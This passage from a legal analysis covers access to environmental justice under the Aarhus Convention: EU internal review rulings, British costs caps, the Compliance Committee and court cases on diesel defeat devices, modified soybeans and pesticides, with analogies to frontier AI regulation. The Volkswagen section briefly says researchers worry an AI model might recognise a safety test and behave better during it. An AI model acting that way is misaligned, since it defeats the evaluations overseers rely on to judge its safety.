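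Under this standard, a claimant has little chance where competent scientists disagree, because the institution's position only has to be plausible. Her chances are better where the institution overlooked a study or misread the law. Robin Wood lost on every point, four years after making its request. Reuters reported that the judges could not fault the Commission for declining to align the criteria with the Paris climate agreement beyond what EU law requires. Carbon Pulse's *Non-profits appeal EU green taxonomy ruling over forestry, bioenergy criteria* (2026) reported an appeal on 29 May, presumably in this case, since the subject matches and the deadline fell that week.

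Organisations sometimes win these challenges. In October 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to reconsider its approval of France's farm-subsidy plan, and the following month it annulled three refusals concerning pesticide approvals. In the French case, ClientEarth and Collectif Nourrir had argued that the plan could not contribute effectively to the EU's climate and environmental objectives. EU law required the Commission to judge how ambitious the plan was and whether it would work, so the court could review the Commission's decision about ambition.

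### When is a body legislating?

Article 2(2) of the Aarhus Convention excludes bodies acting in a legislative capacity, and the Aarhus Regulation repeats the exclusion. One justification is that a law adopted by elected representatives already has the public's authority behind it. But the Convention does not define "legislative capacity", and the EU adopts some important measures without its elected parliament.

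In December 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted an emergency regulation to speed up permits for renewable energy. It created a presumption that such projects were of overriding public interest and let some of them skip environmental assessments. CEE Bankwatch Network, a Czech-based organisation, supports renewable energy, but Gallop (2023), who works there, objected that the regulation undermined environmental and consultation rules "by the back door". The Council had used an emergency power that does not involve the European Parliament, so the regulation was not a "legislative act" under the EU treaties. Bankwatch and an Austrian organisation, Ökobüro, argued that it was therefore open to internal review.

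The General Court dismissed *CEE Bankwatch v Council* in November 2025. It looked at what the Council had done as well as the procedure it had followed. The Council had broad discretion to make political choices, needed no earlier statute to authorise it, and had temporarily overridden parts of several directives. The court considered this legislative activity, so the Council could reject the request as inadmissible.

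Judging a measure by its substance has some merit, since a measure that overrides statutes does what a statute does. But Richelle and Bertram point out that the democratic justification fits badly here, because the Parliament had no part in the regulation. They also criticise the court for listing features of this one measure without giving a general test, and warn that it may have created an "Aarhus-free zone" for emergency measures. Governments that want to avoid review would then have a reason to declare an emergency. Appeals in this case and a parallel one are pending before the Court of Justice.

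### *GLAN*: an attack on legislation "in reality"

*CEE Bankwatch* was a direct challenge to a measure that turned out to be legislative. The organisations in *GLAN* challenged a plainly administrative decision, but they objected to the statutes behind it.

The European Climate Law of 2021 requires the EU to cut its net emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. A second statute, an earlier version of which the families had challenged in *Carvalho*, requires a 40 per cent cut from 2005 levels in sectors such as transport, buildings and agriculture. The Parliament and the Council adopted both. In June 2023 the Commission issued an implementing decision that converted the second target into an annual allowance in tonnes for each country. Global Legal Action Network (GLAN) and Climate Action Network Europe (CAN-Europe) asked the Commission to review this decision.

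They argued that the allowances were inadequate because the 55 per cent target behind them was too low. They said that Ursula von der Leyen's political programme had settled the figure before the Commission assessed it, and that the Commission's impact assessment of September 2020 had neglected the EU's fair share of the global effort and had not examined whether larger cuts were feasible. They wanted a target of 60 or even 65 per cent. The Commission refused the request in December 2023, saying that calculating the allowances was arithmetic because the legislature had fixed both the target and the method.

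The General Court upheld the refusal on 2 September 2026. It first reasoned that an implementing decision can specify the details of a statute but cannot amend it, so the Commission would have acted unlawfully by calculating the allowances from a stricter target. Internal review is a request that a body correct its own act, and the Commission had no power to change the target.

The court then turned to the exclusion of legislation. The organisations had formally named the implementing decision in their request, but they identified no failing specific to it. They could have argued, for instance, that the Commission had used the wrong national emissions data or had bypassed the committee of national representatives that supervises such decisions. All their arguments were "in reality" about targets that the legislature had set, and addressing those arguments to the Commission did not change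 that.

The judges gave two broader reasons. The first was institutional balance, the principle that each EU institution must stay within its own powers and respect those of the others. The second was legal certainty, because people need to be able to foresee which rules apply to them, and could not if the Commission might question a statute whenever it had to apply one. The first reason is persuasive as applied to the Commission, since an executive that could ignore a climate target for being too weak could presumably also ignore one for being too strict.

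### The impact assessment and what remains open

The organisations did better on the impact assessment, although it did not help them. The Commission had said that nobody could challenge the assessment through internal review because it had no legal effects. The court called this an error of law. An organisation may rely on defects in a preparatory document when it challenges the final administrative act, provided the defects help to show that the act breaks environmental law. The Commission had also been wrong to treat a single statute as the only relevant environmental law.

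But the Commission needed only one good reason, and the court accepted that the 2020 assessment was part of the Commission's legislative activity because it had prepared the ground for a legislative proposal. This is a little hard to reconcile with the court's statement, a few paragraphs earlier, that the Commission does not itself act in a legislative capacity when it prepares impact assessments. The ruling on preparatory documents should therefore help claimants only where the study led to an administrative act, not a statute.

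The judgment also leaves room for a plea of illegality. Article 277 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a party to a court case argue that the general act behind a contested decision is itself invalid. The General Court held that only the EU Courts can consider such a plea, so the Commission cannot do so during internal review. In their written arguments the organisations denied raising one, but at the hearing they said they had relied on it implicitly. The court found that, even on a generous reading, they had not directed it at the Commission's reasons for calling the request inadmissible.

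They also had not argued that the court's reading of the Aarhus Regulation violated the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU Charter. The Court of Justice had used that article to open the Austrian courts to environmental organisations, and it would be interesting to see the EU Courts answer the same argument about access to their own courts.

The organisations had two months and ten days from notification to appeal on points of law, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Greenhouse gas emission allocations* (2026). That period probably ended in mid-November. GLAN's *EU Court rejects 2030 climate targets case on procedural grounds* (2026) did not mention an appeal, and none appears to have been reported since.

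### Who can make the legislature explain itself?

In Verfassungsblog's *Who Can Demand Justification for the EU's Climate Ambition?* (2026), Christina Eckes and Maiju Mähönen accept that the Commission cannot rewrite legislation through its implementing powers, but they object that nobody else seems able to bring the EU's targets before a court. *Plaumann* rules out nearly all direct challenges, and *GLAN* rules out internal review. The question can reach the Court of Justice through a national court, but only if someone finds a suitable national case and the judge agrees to refer it. Nobody knows whether a plea of illegality would work. The Court of Justice has long maintained that the treaties provide a "complete system of legal remedies", which Eckes and Mähönen find unconvincing where a central policy choice has serious consequences for fundamental rights.

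They draw on the philosopher Rainer Forst, who holds that legitimate authority must be able to give adequate reasons to the people subject to it. National courts and the Strasbourg Court have made governments defend their climate policies in this way, but the EU has not yet had to defend its own targets. Similarly, GLAN says the Commission never contested its claim that the EU's 2030 targets are consistent with 3°C of warming, and the General Court did not rule on the point.

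The problem will probably recur with the 2040 target. The EU's scientific advisory board recommended domestic emissions cuts of 90 to 95 per cent. The legislature chose 90 per cent but allowed international credits to count for up to five percentage points of that, so domestic cuts could be as low as 85 per cent.

The critics and the court are partly addressing different questions. Institutional balance explains why the Commission must apply a statute it considers inadequate, but not why judges, who can annul EU legislation when a member state challenges it, should be unable to hear the same challenge from an organisation. The obstacle to such a challenge is *Plaumann*, which the General Court could not have removed in a case about internal review.

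### Where there is no statute at all

Unlike the organisations in *GLAN*, someone who complains that the legislature has made no rules has no decision to name in their request. The Aarhus Regulation covers omissions, but only failures to adopt non-legislative acts. It might help with a kind of non-enforcement, such as the Commission missing a statutory deadline for setting a pollution limit, but it cannot make the Parliament and the Council pass a law. An attempt to make the Commission propose one would probably fail too, because the court counted even a study for a proposal as legislative activity.

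A right to challenge decisions about frontier AI would have the same limits if it copied Aarhus. Suppose a statute told a regulator, whether a national agency or the Commission's AI Office, to decide which models need safety testing. An organisation could challenge the regulator's criteria, as Robin Wood challenged the forestry criteria, but would probably have to show a manifest error. It could not challenge criteria the legislature had written into the statute, or the absence of any statute. Unless the Court of Justice reverses *CEE Bankwatch* on appeal, the exclusion could also cover emergency rules on AI that governments adopted without involving a parliament.

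## Costs, remedies and the record of wide standing

Standing is of little use to an organisation that cannot afford the costs of losing, or that wins its case after the builders have cleared the site. Article 9(4) of the Aarhus Convention therefore sets minimum standards for every procedure that the treaty requires states to provide. Claimants must be able to get a remedy that is adequate and works in practice, which can mean an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something). The procedures must also be fair and reasonably quick, and must not be "prohibitively expensive". Courts must also give their decisions in writing and make them publicly accessible. Landmark Chambers' *Article 9(4)* examines the text in detail.

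In England, a court that finds a planning decision unlawful usually quashes it, and the authority then has to decide again. That remedy is adequate if, for example, work on a power station has not started, but it cannot restore a wood that the developer felled while the case was pending. An injunction can stop the work until the case is decided, but English judges commonly ask a claimant who wants one to promise compensation for the delay if the claim fails. A conservation group is unlikely to be able to make that promise for a month's delay to a motorway. Under English procedural rules, judges must now take care that such terms do not make an environmental claim prohibitively expensive.

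The EU's Court of Justice explained what "prohibitively expensive" means in *Edwards* (2013), a case that began with a permit for a cement works in Rugby. A local resident, Mrs Pallikaropoulos, had lost in Britain's highest court, and the two opposing public bodies billed her about £88,000 for that appeal alone. The Court held that costs must not exceed the claimant's means and must not be objectively unreasonable. To judge reasonableness, a court may consider the claimant's prospects of success, what is at stake for the claimant and for the environment, how complex the law is, and whether the claim is frivolous.

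### The British costs cap in pounds

The loser of a lawsuit in England and Wales normally pays the winner's reasonable costs as well as its own. Since 2013, caps have limited how much of the winner's costs the loser pays in environmental claims under Aarhus. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the cap is £5,000 for an individual claimant, £10,000 for any other claimant and £35,000 for a public body.

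Suppose an organisation spends £50,000 on its own lawyers, a government department spends £60,000, and a judge considers both bills reasonable. The figures are invented, but the department's bill is small compared with those in *Edwards*.

| Result | What the organisation pays without the cap | What it pays with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| It loses | £110,000 (its own £50,000 and the department's £60,000) | £60,000 (its own £50,000 and £10,000 of the department's) |
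| It wins | Nothing | £15,000 (its own £50,000 less the £35,000 it recovers) |

A successful organisation is therefore £15,000 worse off under the cap. Most would accept that, because they can negotiate with their own lawyers but cannot control what the government spends.

*The Civil Procedure (Amendment No. 2) Rules 2023* allow a judge to raise, lower or remove the default caps, provided that this does not make the claim prohibitively expensive. The claimant must disclose its finances, including money others have put towards the case.

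The Compliance Committee helped create the cap. In 2010, on a complaint by ClientEarth, it found that Britain had failed to keep environmental litigation affordable, and the cap followed three years later. In 2017 the government gave judges the power to vary the cap, and the Committee objected that claimants could no longer be sure at the outset how much they could lose. The Ministry of Justice's *Access to Justice in relation to the Aarhus Convention* (2024) sought views on the Committee's outstanding recommendations. In May 2025 a minister wrote to the Committee with a plan to bring England and Wales into compliance "over the coming years", according to Parallel Parliament's *Aarhus Convention*.

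The government has since moved towards weakening the cap. In November 2025 a taskforce it had commissioned to speed up nuclear construction recommended higher caps. According to EconoTimes' *UK Sets 2027 Deadline for Environmental Legal-Cost Rule Changes* (2026), the taskforce wanted to adjust the caps for inflation, double them at each stage of a challenge, and remove the protection where a court finds that a claimant has misused judicial review (the procedure for challenging a public body's decision). A crowdfunded claimant's cap would be 70 per cent of the money it had raised.

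Adjusting the organisation's £10,000 cap for inflation since 2013 would raise it to roughly £14,000, which is hard to object to. The crowdfunding rule would matter much more. If the organisation had raised £100,000 from the public, its cap would be £70,000. The department spent less than that, so the cap would not protect the organisation.

Parallel Parliament's *Planning* notes that Lord Banner, a planning barrister who reviewed challenges to infrastructure projects for the government in 2024, recommended no change to the default caps. But in March 2026 the courts minister accepted the taskforce's proposal to adjust them (Sackman 2026, *Aarhus Convention*). The government plans to ask the committee that writes the court rules to make the changes by the end of 2027, and says they will respect Britain's international obligations (UK government 2026). It has not settled the new figures.

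In Ireland, new regulations allow someone who successfully challenges a decision on environmental grounds to recover only part of her costs, up to a fixed scale, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Means over merit*. The Irish Times' *Environmental groups take challenge to legal costs caps in successful cases* (2026) reports that two environmental organisations have asked the High Court to strike the regulations down. The limit is an odd way to discourage bad claims, since it doesn't affect claimants who lose. Scotland, by contrast, may extend costs protection to some cases in the lower courts. The Scottish Civil Justice Council's *Widening the availability of costs protection in environmental cases* (2026) describes plans to revise a proposal to do so.

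### How the Compliance Committee handles a complaint

The Committee consists of nine unpaid, independent experts. The parties set out its procedure in Decision I/7, adopted at their first meeting in 2002.

1. Any person or organisation may complain that a party has broken the treaty. The complainant need not be a victim, or even live in the country. Governments can also bring cases about each other or themselves, but they hardly ever do.
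2. The Committee decides whether to admit the complaint. It rejects complaints that are anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable. It considers whether the complainant could have gone to a national court, but does not insist on this where the national procedure would take unreasonably long or obviously would not help.
3. The government has up to five months to reply. The Committee usually holds a hearing with both sides, and lets both comment on its draft findings.
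4. The Committee adopts its findings and recommendations. A cooperative government can start to act on them at once.
5. The Meeting of the Parties, which normally takes place every four years, decides whether to endorse the findings and what to do about any breach. The Committee then monitors progress and reports to the next meeting.

Endorsement matters because the findings are not binding on their own. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, two legal academics, explain that endorsed findings represent the parties' agreed reading of the treaty, which anyone interpreting it should take into account.

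The parties can respond to a breach with advice, recommendations, a request for a timetable, a declaration of non-compliance or a formal caution. Their last resort is to suspend the offender's special rights and privileges under the treaty, and nobody can impose a fine. In 2021 the parties decided to suspend the rights of Belarus, whose authorities had dissolved an anti-nuclear organisation, and Belarus left the treaty the following year. The procedure works better on governments that care about their reputation. Both the British costs cap and the EU's 2021 reform of internal review followed adverse findings.

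The Committee is also slow. It adopted its findings on ACCC/C/2017/150, a 2017 complaint about Britain's bill for withdrawing from the EU, in October 2025. Bechtel (2025), in *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, called the Committee overburdened but arguably the most effective body of its kind. Bechtel works for ClientEarth, which regularly uses the Committee.

### The dispute at the 2025 meeting

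The parties to the Convention met in Geneva from 17 to 20 November 2025, and the agenda included breaches by both Britain and the EU. Before the meeting, the Council of the European Union (2025) recorded that one finding against the EU concerned public access to the courts over final decisions on state aid.

According to the official EU account, the Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025), the EU and its member states proposed postponing all findings that the Committee had adopted shortly before the meeting, and taking them up at an extraordinary meeting in 2026. They argued that the findings were too long and complex to assess in the time available. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg give a more critical account, in which Britain led the attempt with EU support and wanted to put off any discussion of the findings until the next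 ordinary meeting, in 2029.

The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. The treaty's trust fund held only about $20,000 for 2026, and the secretariat warned, according to the Council's note, that a lack of money could affect an extraordinary meeting. A postponement to 2026 could therefore easily have stretched to 2029.

Áine Ryall, who chaired the Committee, told the parties that meeting all their deadlines had placed an enormous burden on it and the secretariat. Eleanor Sharpston, who was the Advocate General in the Slovak bear case and now sits on the Committee, told them, "you change the rules for the future, you do not retrofit them". Barritt and Leino-Sandberg report that the EU then changed its position. The parties agreed by consensus to postpone only the decision on Britain. Britain also reserved its position on any new interpretation of its obligations contained in the decisions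 about other countries.

The complaint about timing has some merit for the British finding, which the Committee adopted only weeks before the meeting. It is much weaker for the findings against the EU, which evidently had time to read them, since the Council of the European Union (2025) had settled the EU's position on 4 November. Britain also had a substantive reason to resist, because the finding on public consultation about draft laws comes close to covering legislatures, which the treaty excludes. British representatives said that endorsing the findings would amount to "constitutional upheaval".

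Two other episodes affected the Committee's independence. The European Commission nominated a member of its own legal service for a seat, and the chair, Norway and Switzerland objected that serving officials do not sit on the Committee. The Commission then agreed to a compromise candidate. The parties also kept contributions to the treaty's budget voluntary, as the EU had proposed.

The EU's attitude matters most because the EU casts 27 of the 48 votes when every party attends, enough to block any decision (European Commission, 2025). Designers of a similar body for another field should expect the governments it criticises to control its membership, budget and conclusions, unless the treaty prevents this.

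### How often organisations sue and win

In a 2018 study for the German government's environmental advisory council, Alexander Schmidt and Michael Zschiesche tested the prediction, often made by critics of wide standing, that it leads to a flood of weak lawsuits. They found that recognised environmental associations brought about 35 cases a year across Germany between 2013 and 2016. The associations won nearly half of them, at least in part, far above the usual success rate in German administrative courts.

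So the associations did not flood the courts, and they seem to have chosen their cases carefully. That selection limits what the study can show about wider access, because the additional cases might well be weaker if suing became easier or cheaper. The study also covers only the four years just before Germany widened its rules in 2017. Even when an association wins, the authority may only have to redo an assessment, after which it can approve the same project.

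British figures on large projects look much less favourable to claimants. The Ministry of Justice's *Judicial Review Reforms Beyond Nationally Significant Infrastructure* (2026) summarises evidence from Lord Banner's review of October 2024 that challenges to nationally significant projects, such as big power stations, rarely succeeded and took around 16 months on average to conclude. Judges had refused permission on the papers in 11 cases, and nine of those claimants then asked for a hearing. The Law Gazette reports that by November 2025 the nuclear power stations at Hinkley Point and Sizewell had faced seven challenges between them, of which six had failed and one was pending.

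These figures cover every kind of claimant, so they cannot be used to compare the success of environmental organisations with that of neighbours, councils or commercial rivals. They also concern a few very large projects, whose developers can afford excellent lawyers. They are therefore not directly comparable with the German success rate.

Restricting organisations' standing might not stop the cases that British ministers complain about. In April 2026 a judge used new powers for the first time to end a hopeless challenge quickly, which a parish council had brought over a solar farm in Kent.

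### Delay to energy and housing projects

Delay is the most serious objection to wide standing, because a claimant who loses can still do a lot of damage. Dumitriu (2026), in *The real problem with JR*, cites an estimate by National Highways, the public company that runs England's main roads, that the average legal delay to a major road scheme costs taxpayers £60 million to £120 million. Most of this pays for workers to stand idle while materials get more expensive.

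The costs cap seems to matter little next to those sums. In the example above, removing it would make a losing organisation pay the department's full £60,000, a thousandth of the lower estimate. That would deter poorer claimants, including some with good cases, but it would not compensate anyone for the delay or deter a rich opponent. Faster courts address the delay directly, and none of the following measures changes who may sue. Claimants challenging nationally significant projects now go straight to an oral hearing, and those whose claims the judge considers totally without merit cannot appeal. The Ministry of Justice expects its full package to save up to six months of court time in cases that go all the way. The government also plans to offer some nuclear developers compensation if they keep building during a lawsuit and then lose.

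Lawsuits cause only part of the delay. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the consent process for a large project typically takes two and a half years, and recently it has often taken up to four and a half. For Sizewell C, eight years passed between the first consultation and the application.

A critic can reply that fear of lawsuits also lengthens the earlier stages. Examiners asked 17 written questions about Hinkley Point C in 2012 and 2,229 about Sizewell C ten years later. The taskforce attributed this increase to several causes, including neglect of precedent, aversion to risk and objectors who repeatedly submit the same material. Its figures do not isolate the effect of fear of lawsuits, so this part of the objection remains unresolved. The same fear presumably also makes some authorities obey the law when they otherwise would not,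 and court statistics do not measure that effect either.

There is even less evidence for housing. The Ministry of Justice acknowledged in July 2026 that the extent of the delays outside the regime for nationally significant projects was not yet clear, and asked the public for evidence.

### Who chooses the cases, and who makes the policy

Environmental organisations are unelected, as are the developers who sue over refused permits, and their donors may care more about wildlife than about soil. Under Aarhus, however, a claimant wins only by showing that someone broke the law, which in a democracy an elected legislature has usually made or at least authorised. The organisation chooses whether to bring a question to court, and the court decides it under that law.

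That reply does not fully answer the worry about selective enforcement. With about 35 lawsuits a year, German associations could challenge only a small fraction of official decisions, so their preferences must have affected which laws courts enforced. Their success rate suggests that they were good at finding illegal decisions, but it doesn't measure whether those decisions were the most harmful ones. Regulators are selective too, and they rarely challenge their own decisions in court.

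The last objection is that judges end up making policy. In *Finch* (2024), for example, the UK Supreme Court held that the environmental assessment for an oil project in Surrey had to cover emissions from burning the oil, not just from extracting it. Some may see this as climate policy, and others as an ordinary reading of a rule that requires authorities to assess a project's effects. That disagreement is about where law ends and policy begins, so it can't be settled with statistics about lawsuits. But the ruling did not forbid the project, and Parliament can change the rule. The nuclear taskforce asked the government to reverse *Finch* for low-carbon electricity projects. The government answered that the judgment concerned fossil fuels and had limited relevance to nuclear power.

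In May 2026 British ministers announced a more drastic plan to limit court challenges, under which Parliament itself could authorise a few critical energy projects. Dumitriu expects this would make legal challenges almost certain to fail. The government might argue that such a vote counts as legislation and so falls outside the treaty. But the vote would do the same job as a permit, approving one power station on one site, and permits are the decisions for which Aarhus most clearly guarantees a right to sue.

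## Nuclear power, modified organisms, chemicals and vehicle software as test cases

When an authority approves a dangerous technology, it relies on engineers, toxicologists or biologists. An organisation that disagrees with them has to persuade judges who usually have no scientific training. European organisations have brought such challenges over engine software, modified soybeans, a plastic softener, pesticides and nuclear reactors. They have mostly won when they showed that the authority had misread a rule, skipped a step or failed to answer its own scientific advisers, and mostly lost when they asked judges to prefer a different scientific assessment.

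### Engine software that responded to the weather

The Volkswagen emissions scandal led to the clearest of these cases, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Deutsche Umwelthilfe eV v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2022). Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, air pollutants that car makers can reduce by feeding some of the exhaust gas back into the engine. Volkswagen's software for the diesel Golf Plus did this properly during the laboratory approval test but cut it back on the road, where the cars exceeded the legal limit. Volkswagen had not told Germany's motor transport authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), about the software, and in October 2015 the KBA ordered the company to remove it.

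Volkswagen's updated software varied the recirculation with the outside temperature. It worked fully above 15°C, at 85 per cent between −9°C and 11°C, and not at all below −9°C. The KBA approved the update in June 2016. Deutsche Umwelthilfe (DUH), an environmental association, appealed to the KBA that November, got no decision, and went to court in April 2018.

DUH argued that the update was itself a "defeat device". EU law bans these devices and defines them as any design element that weakens the emission controls in conditions reasonably expected in normal driving. The average temperature in Germany in 2018 was 10.4°C, so the controls would not be working fully on an average day.

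### Why German law refused to hear DUH

German administrative law starts from individual rights, as the dispute over Trianel's power station showed. The administrative court in Schleswig-Holstein thought the ban on defeat devices did not protect citizens individually, so the approval impaired nobody's rights. DUH was a recognised association, but the statute exempts such associations from showing an impaired right only when they challenge certain listed decisions. The only relevant item covered approvals of "projects". The court understood a project to be a fixed installation or a direct intervention in the landscape, whereas the KBA had approved a product. Lawmakers had expressly left products out when they amended the statute in 2017.

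So DUH could have challenged the permit for a single large incinerator, but not the approval of software for a whole range of cars. The same problem would arise with a frontier AI model, because it is a product, even though the data centre that runs it is an installation.

The German court asked the Court of Justice whether this was compatible with Article 9(3) of the Aarhus Convention, which lets states set "criteria" for going to court. It thought the criteria might concern only who can sue, or might also let a state exclude certain kinds of decision from challenge. A practical argument for allowing such exclusions was that authorities approve an enormous number of products, and a state might reasonably want to protect most of those approvals from lawsuits.

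The Court of Justice chose the narrower reading in November 2022. It held that the criteria concern who may sue, so a state cannot use them to exempt whole categories of environmental law from challenge. The Court added that Article 9(3) is not limited to decisions with serious environmental effects, and that an approval covering many vehicles is in any case not a minor decision. It also did not accept that Germany needed the restriction to prevent an *actio popularis*, because Germany had already decided which associations could go to court by approving them.

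The KBA also argued that the ban on defeat devices was not environmental law, because the EU had adopted it as a technical rule to harmonise the car market. The Court looked instead at the rule's purpose, which was to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions. This part of the judgment may matter as much as the part about products, since the EU regulates many dangerous products through market rules.

The German court therefore had to interpret its procedural law so that DUH could sue, or disapply the restriction if that proved impossible. In *The Court of Justice confirms environmental NGOs can challenge all violations*, ClientEarth expected the ruling to have the greatest effect in Central and Eastern Europe, where many countries still let organisations challenge only certain permits and planning decisions.

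### What DUH had to prove, and what it won

EU law allows a defeat device if it is needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and to operate the vehicle safely. The Court of Justice has held that the device must prevent immediate risks of damage or accident that are serious enough to create a specific hazard while someone is driving. There must also have been no other technical solution when the authority gave its approval. Even a device that meets these conditions is unlawful if it would operate for most of the year. Higher research or maintenance costs do not justify a device, because the legislature had already considered the industry's costs when it set the emission limits.

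These conditions left the KBA little room for technical judgment. DUH had to show that the software reduced the controls at ordinary temperatures, which nobody seriously disputed, and defeat Volkswagen's argument about protecting the engine. It did not have to estimate how many people the extra pollution would harm, or show that the KBA's engineers were incompetent.

DUH largely succeeded in February 2023, when the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Verwaltungsgericht annulled part of the approval in *Urteil 3 A 113/18* (2023). In January 2024 the same court extended its approach to 62 diesel models from Volkswagen, Audi and Seat, and required the KBA to take "appropriate measures", according to Business Report's *Another 'dieselgate' blow for Volkswagen as German court rejects software fix* (2024). Volkswagen promised to appeal and saw "no threat" that the authorities would take its cars off the road,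 according to Transport Topics' *Court Rejects VW's Plan to Fix Engines With Software Update*.

The appeal court dismissed Volkswagen's and the KBA's appeals in the Golf case in September 2025. *OVG* (dpa-AFX, 2025) reports that the court found two unlawful defeat devices in the update. The KBA must promptly order Volkswagen to make the cars comply with the law within a reasonable time. The court did not allow a further appeal, but Volkswagen and the KBA could still ask the Federal Administrative Court to allow one, so the judgment was not final. Volkswagen maintains that its temperature window is lawful even under the strict test of 2022.

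By then DUH had won in every court that had ruled on the case, but more than nine years had passed since the approval, and most of the cars must have been at least ten years old. The delay makes the case a rather discouraging precedent for frontier AI, which changes every few months.

Researchers worry that an AI model might recognise a safety test and behave better in it than in ordinary use, much as Volkswagen's original software did. DUH could win because the legislature had defined and banned such behaviour. An organisation bringing a similar case against an AI developer would need an equally definite rule.

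### Modified organisms and the Almaty amendment

The Aarhus Convention treats genetically modified organisms separately from other activities. Governments could not agree in 1998 on how far the public should participate in decisions about them, so under the original text states need apply the normal participation rules only "to the extent feasible and appropriate". The parties adopted a firmer replacement at Almaty, Kazakhstan, in May 2005.

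ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Convention on Access to Information* summarises the new Article 6 bis and its annex. Before a state decides whether a modified organism may be released into the environment or sold, it must inform the public and let people participate. Under the annex, applicants cannot keep the environmental risk assessment or their monitoring and emergency plans confidential. States can skip the procedure in some cases, for instance where they have enough experience of releasing a similar organism in comparable conditions.

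The amendment entered into force on 20 April 2025, almost twenty years after its adoption, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Access to Information* (2025). Ukraine provided the last ratification needed, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House. The United Nations lists 33 parties to the amendment. The other 15 parties to Aarhus still have only the vague 1998 wording.

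The amendment does less for access to court than for participation. Article 9(2) automatically covers decisions under Article 6, but covers those under other articles only "where so provided for under national law". The new duties are in Article 6 bis, and the parties did not amend Article 9 to match. If national law does not extend Article 9(2) to decisions under Article 6 bis, an organisation has to rely on the weaker Article 9(3). In any similar right written for another technology, the clauses on participation and lawsuits should refer to the same decisions.

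### TestBioTech and the soybean

The leading EU case on modified organisms went through internal review. In June 2012 the European Commission authorised the sale of food and animal feed made from a Monsanto soybean that resisted certain insects and tolerated the weedkiller glyphosate. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, had found no safety problem with the soybean.

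TestBioTech, a German organisation critical of genetic engineering, and two other groups asked the Commission to review the authorisation. They argued that EFSA had not properly compared the soybean with conventional varieties, had neglected the combined effects of different substances in the plant, and had not adequately examined possible immune reactions. They also wanted the authorisation to require monitoring of health effects after the soybean went on sale. The Commission rejected the request, and the General Court dismissed the organisations' case in December 2016.

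On appeal, TestBioTech complained that the General Court had in effect made it prove that the authorisation was unlawful, which is hard for an organisation that does not run feeding trials. In September 2019, in case C-82/17 P, the Court of Justice held that an organisation must raise serious doubts about the assessment but does not have to prove that the authorisation is unlawful. TestBioTech had not raised such doubts.

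Pointing to a missing study is therefore not enough. If an organisation complains that nobody fed a modified crop to animals for more than 90 days, the Commission can answer that its scientists saw no need for a longer trial, and a judge will probably accept that. The complaint is much stronger if the existing trial produced an abnormal result that the scientists did not explain. To find such a result, however, the organisation needs the data and somebody who can interpret them.

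TestBioTech did better with a purely legal question, which the court could decide without assessing the safety of the soybeans. The Commission had refused to review the authorisations of three other modified soybeans where the complaints concerned the health of people who ate them, because it did not regard this as a matter of environmental law. The General Court annulled that refusal in March 2018, holding that the environmental law open to review includes rules on the health risks of modified organisms.

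### A plastic softener and a Swedish victory

DEHP is a chemical that makes PVC plastic flexible and can damage human reproduction. Under REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, companies need authorisation to use it. In June 2016 the Commission authorised three recycling companies to keep using old PVC that contained it. To do so, it had to find that the social and economic benefits outweighed the risk and that there were no suitable alternatives.

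ClientEarth requested an internal review. It argued that the companies' applications lacked required information, that the Commission had misjudged the benefits and the alternatives, and that it had disregarded the precautionary principle, which allows an authority to act against a serious risk before the science is certain. The Commission considered these arguments and rejected them. ClientEarth then lost in the General Court in 2019 and in the Court of Justice in May 2021 (case C-458/19 P).

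This case was hard to win. The EU Courts treat the check that an application is complete as largely formal, so ClientEarth could not use it to challenge the quality of the companies' data. Weighing the benefits of recycling against a health risk is a complex assessment, which the courts overturn only for a manifest error. A claimant does not show such an error merely by arguing that the Commission should have struck a different balance.

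But a rule that requires weighing can still contain a firm condition. In February 2021 the Court of Justice upheld a judgment in Sweden's favour against a Commission decision authorising lead pigments for paint under the same regulation. Applicants must show that no suitable alternative exists, and the Commission had granted the authorisation despite still having doubts about this. Sweden could therefore argue that the Commission had not met a legal condition, which is easier than arguing that it had assessed the evidence badly. As a member state, Sweden could also challenge the authorisation directly, which ClientEarth could not.

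### Cypermethrin and the reality of precautions

The 2021 reform let organisations request internal review of EU approvals of pesticide ingredients. In *EU Court Advocate General considers EU re-approval of pesticide cypermethrin unlawful*, PAN Europe, a network of groups that campaign against pesticides, describes the first such case to reach the Court of Justice.

According to ClientEarth, EFSA had found that the insecticide cypermethrin posed high risks to aquatic organisms, honeybees, and insects and similar animals outside the treated fields. The Commission still renewed the insecticide's approval in 2021, with conditions meant to reduce those risks. PAN Europe argued that the renewal disregarded EFSA's findings and breached the precautionary principle. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Commission refused to reconsider because of those conditions.

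The General Court sided with the Commission in February 2024. According to Agence Europe's *EU General Court dismisses PAN Europe's action*, the court relied on the distinction between risk assessment and risk management. EFSA assesses risks scientifically, while the Commission manages them, which includes deciding whether precautions can make a risk acceptable. On this view, an unfavourable assessment did not prevent the Commission from renewing the approval.

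In December 2025 the Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the Commission's refusal. PAN Europe's lawyer, quoted in the group's *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved*, says the ruling requires the Commission to explain in detail why it renews an approval when EFSA has raised "critical areas of concern", and bars it from relying on precautions that nobody has shown to be realistic. The lawyer says the Commission must also ensure a thorough examination of the long-term toxicity of the product's ingredients, including their combined effects.

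The ruling limits deference in a sensible place. Judges have good reason to let the Commission decide how much risk to bees is acceptable, which is partly a political question, but the Commission needs evidence to decide whether farmers can actually keep the spray away from the bees, which is a factual one. EFSA, the Commission's own adviser, had identified the danger, and this greatly helped PAN Europe because it did not have to set its own experts against the official ones.

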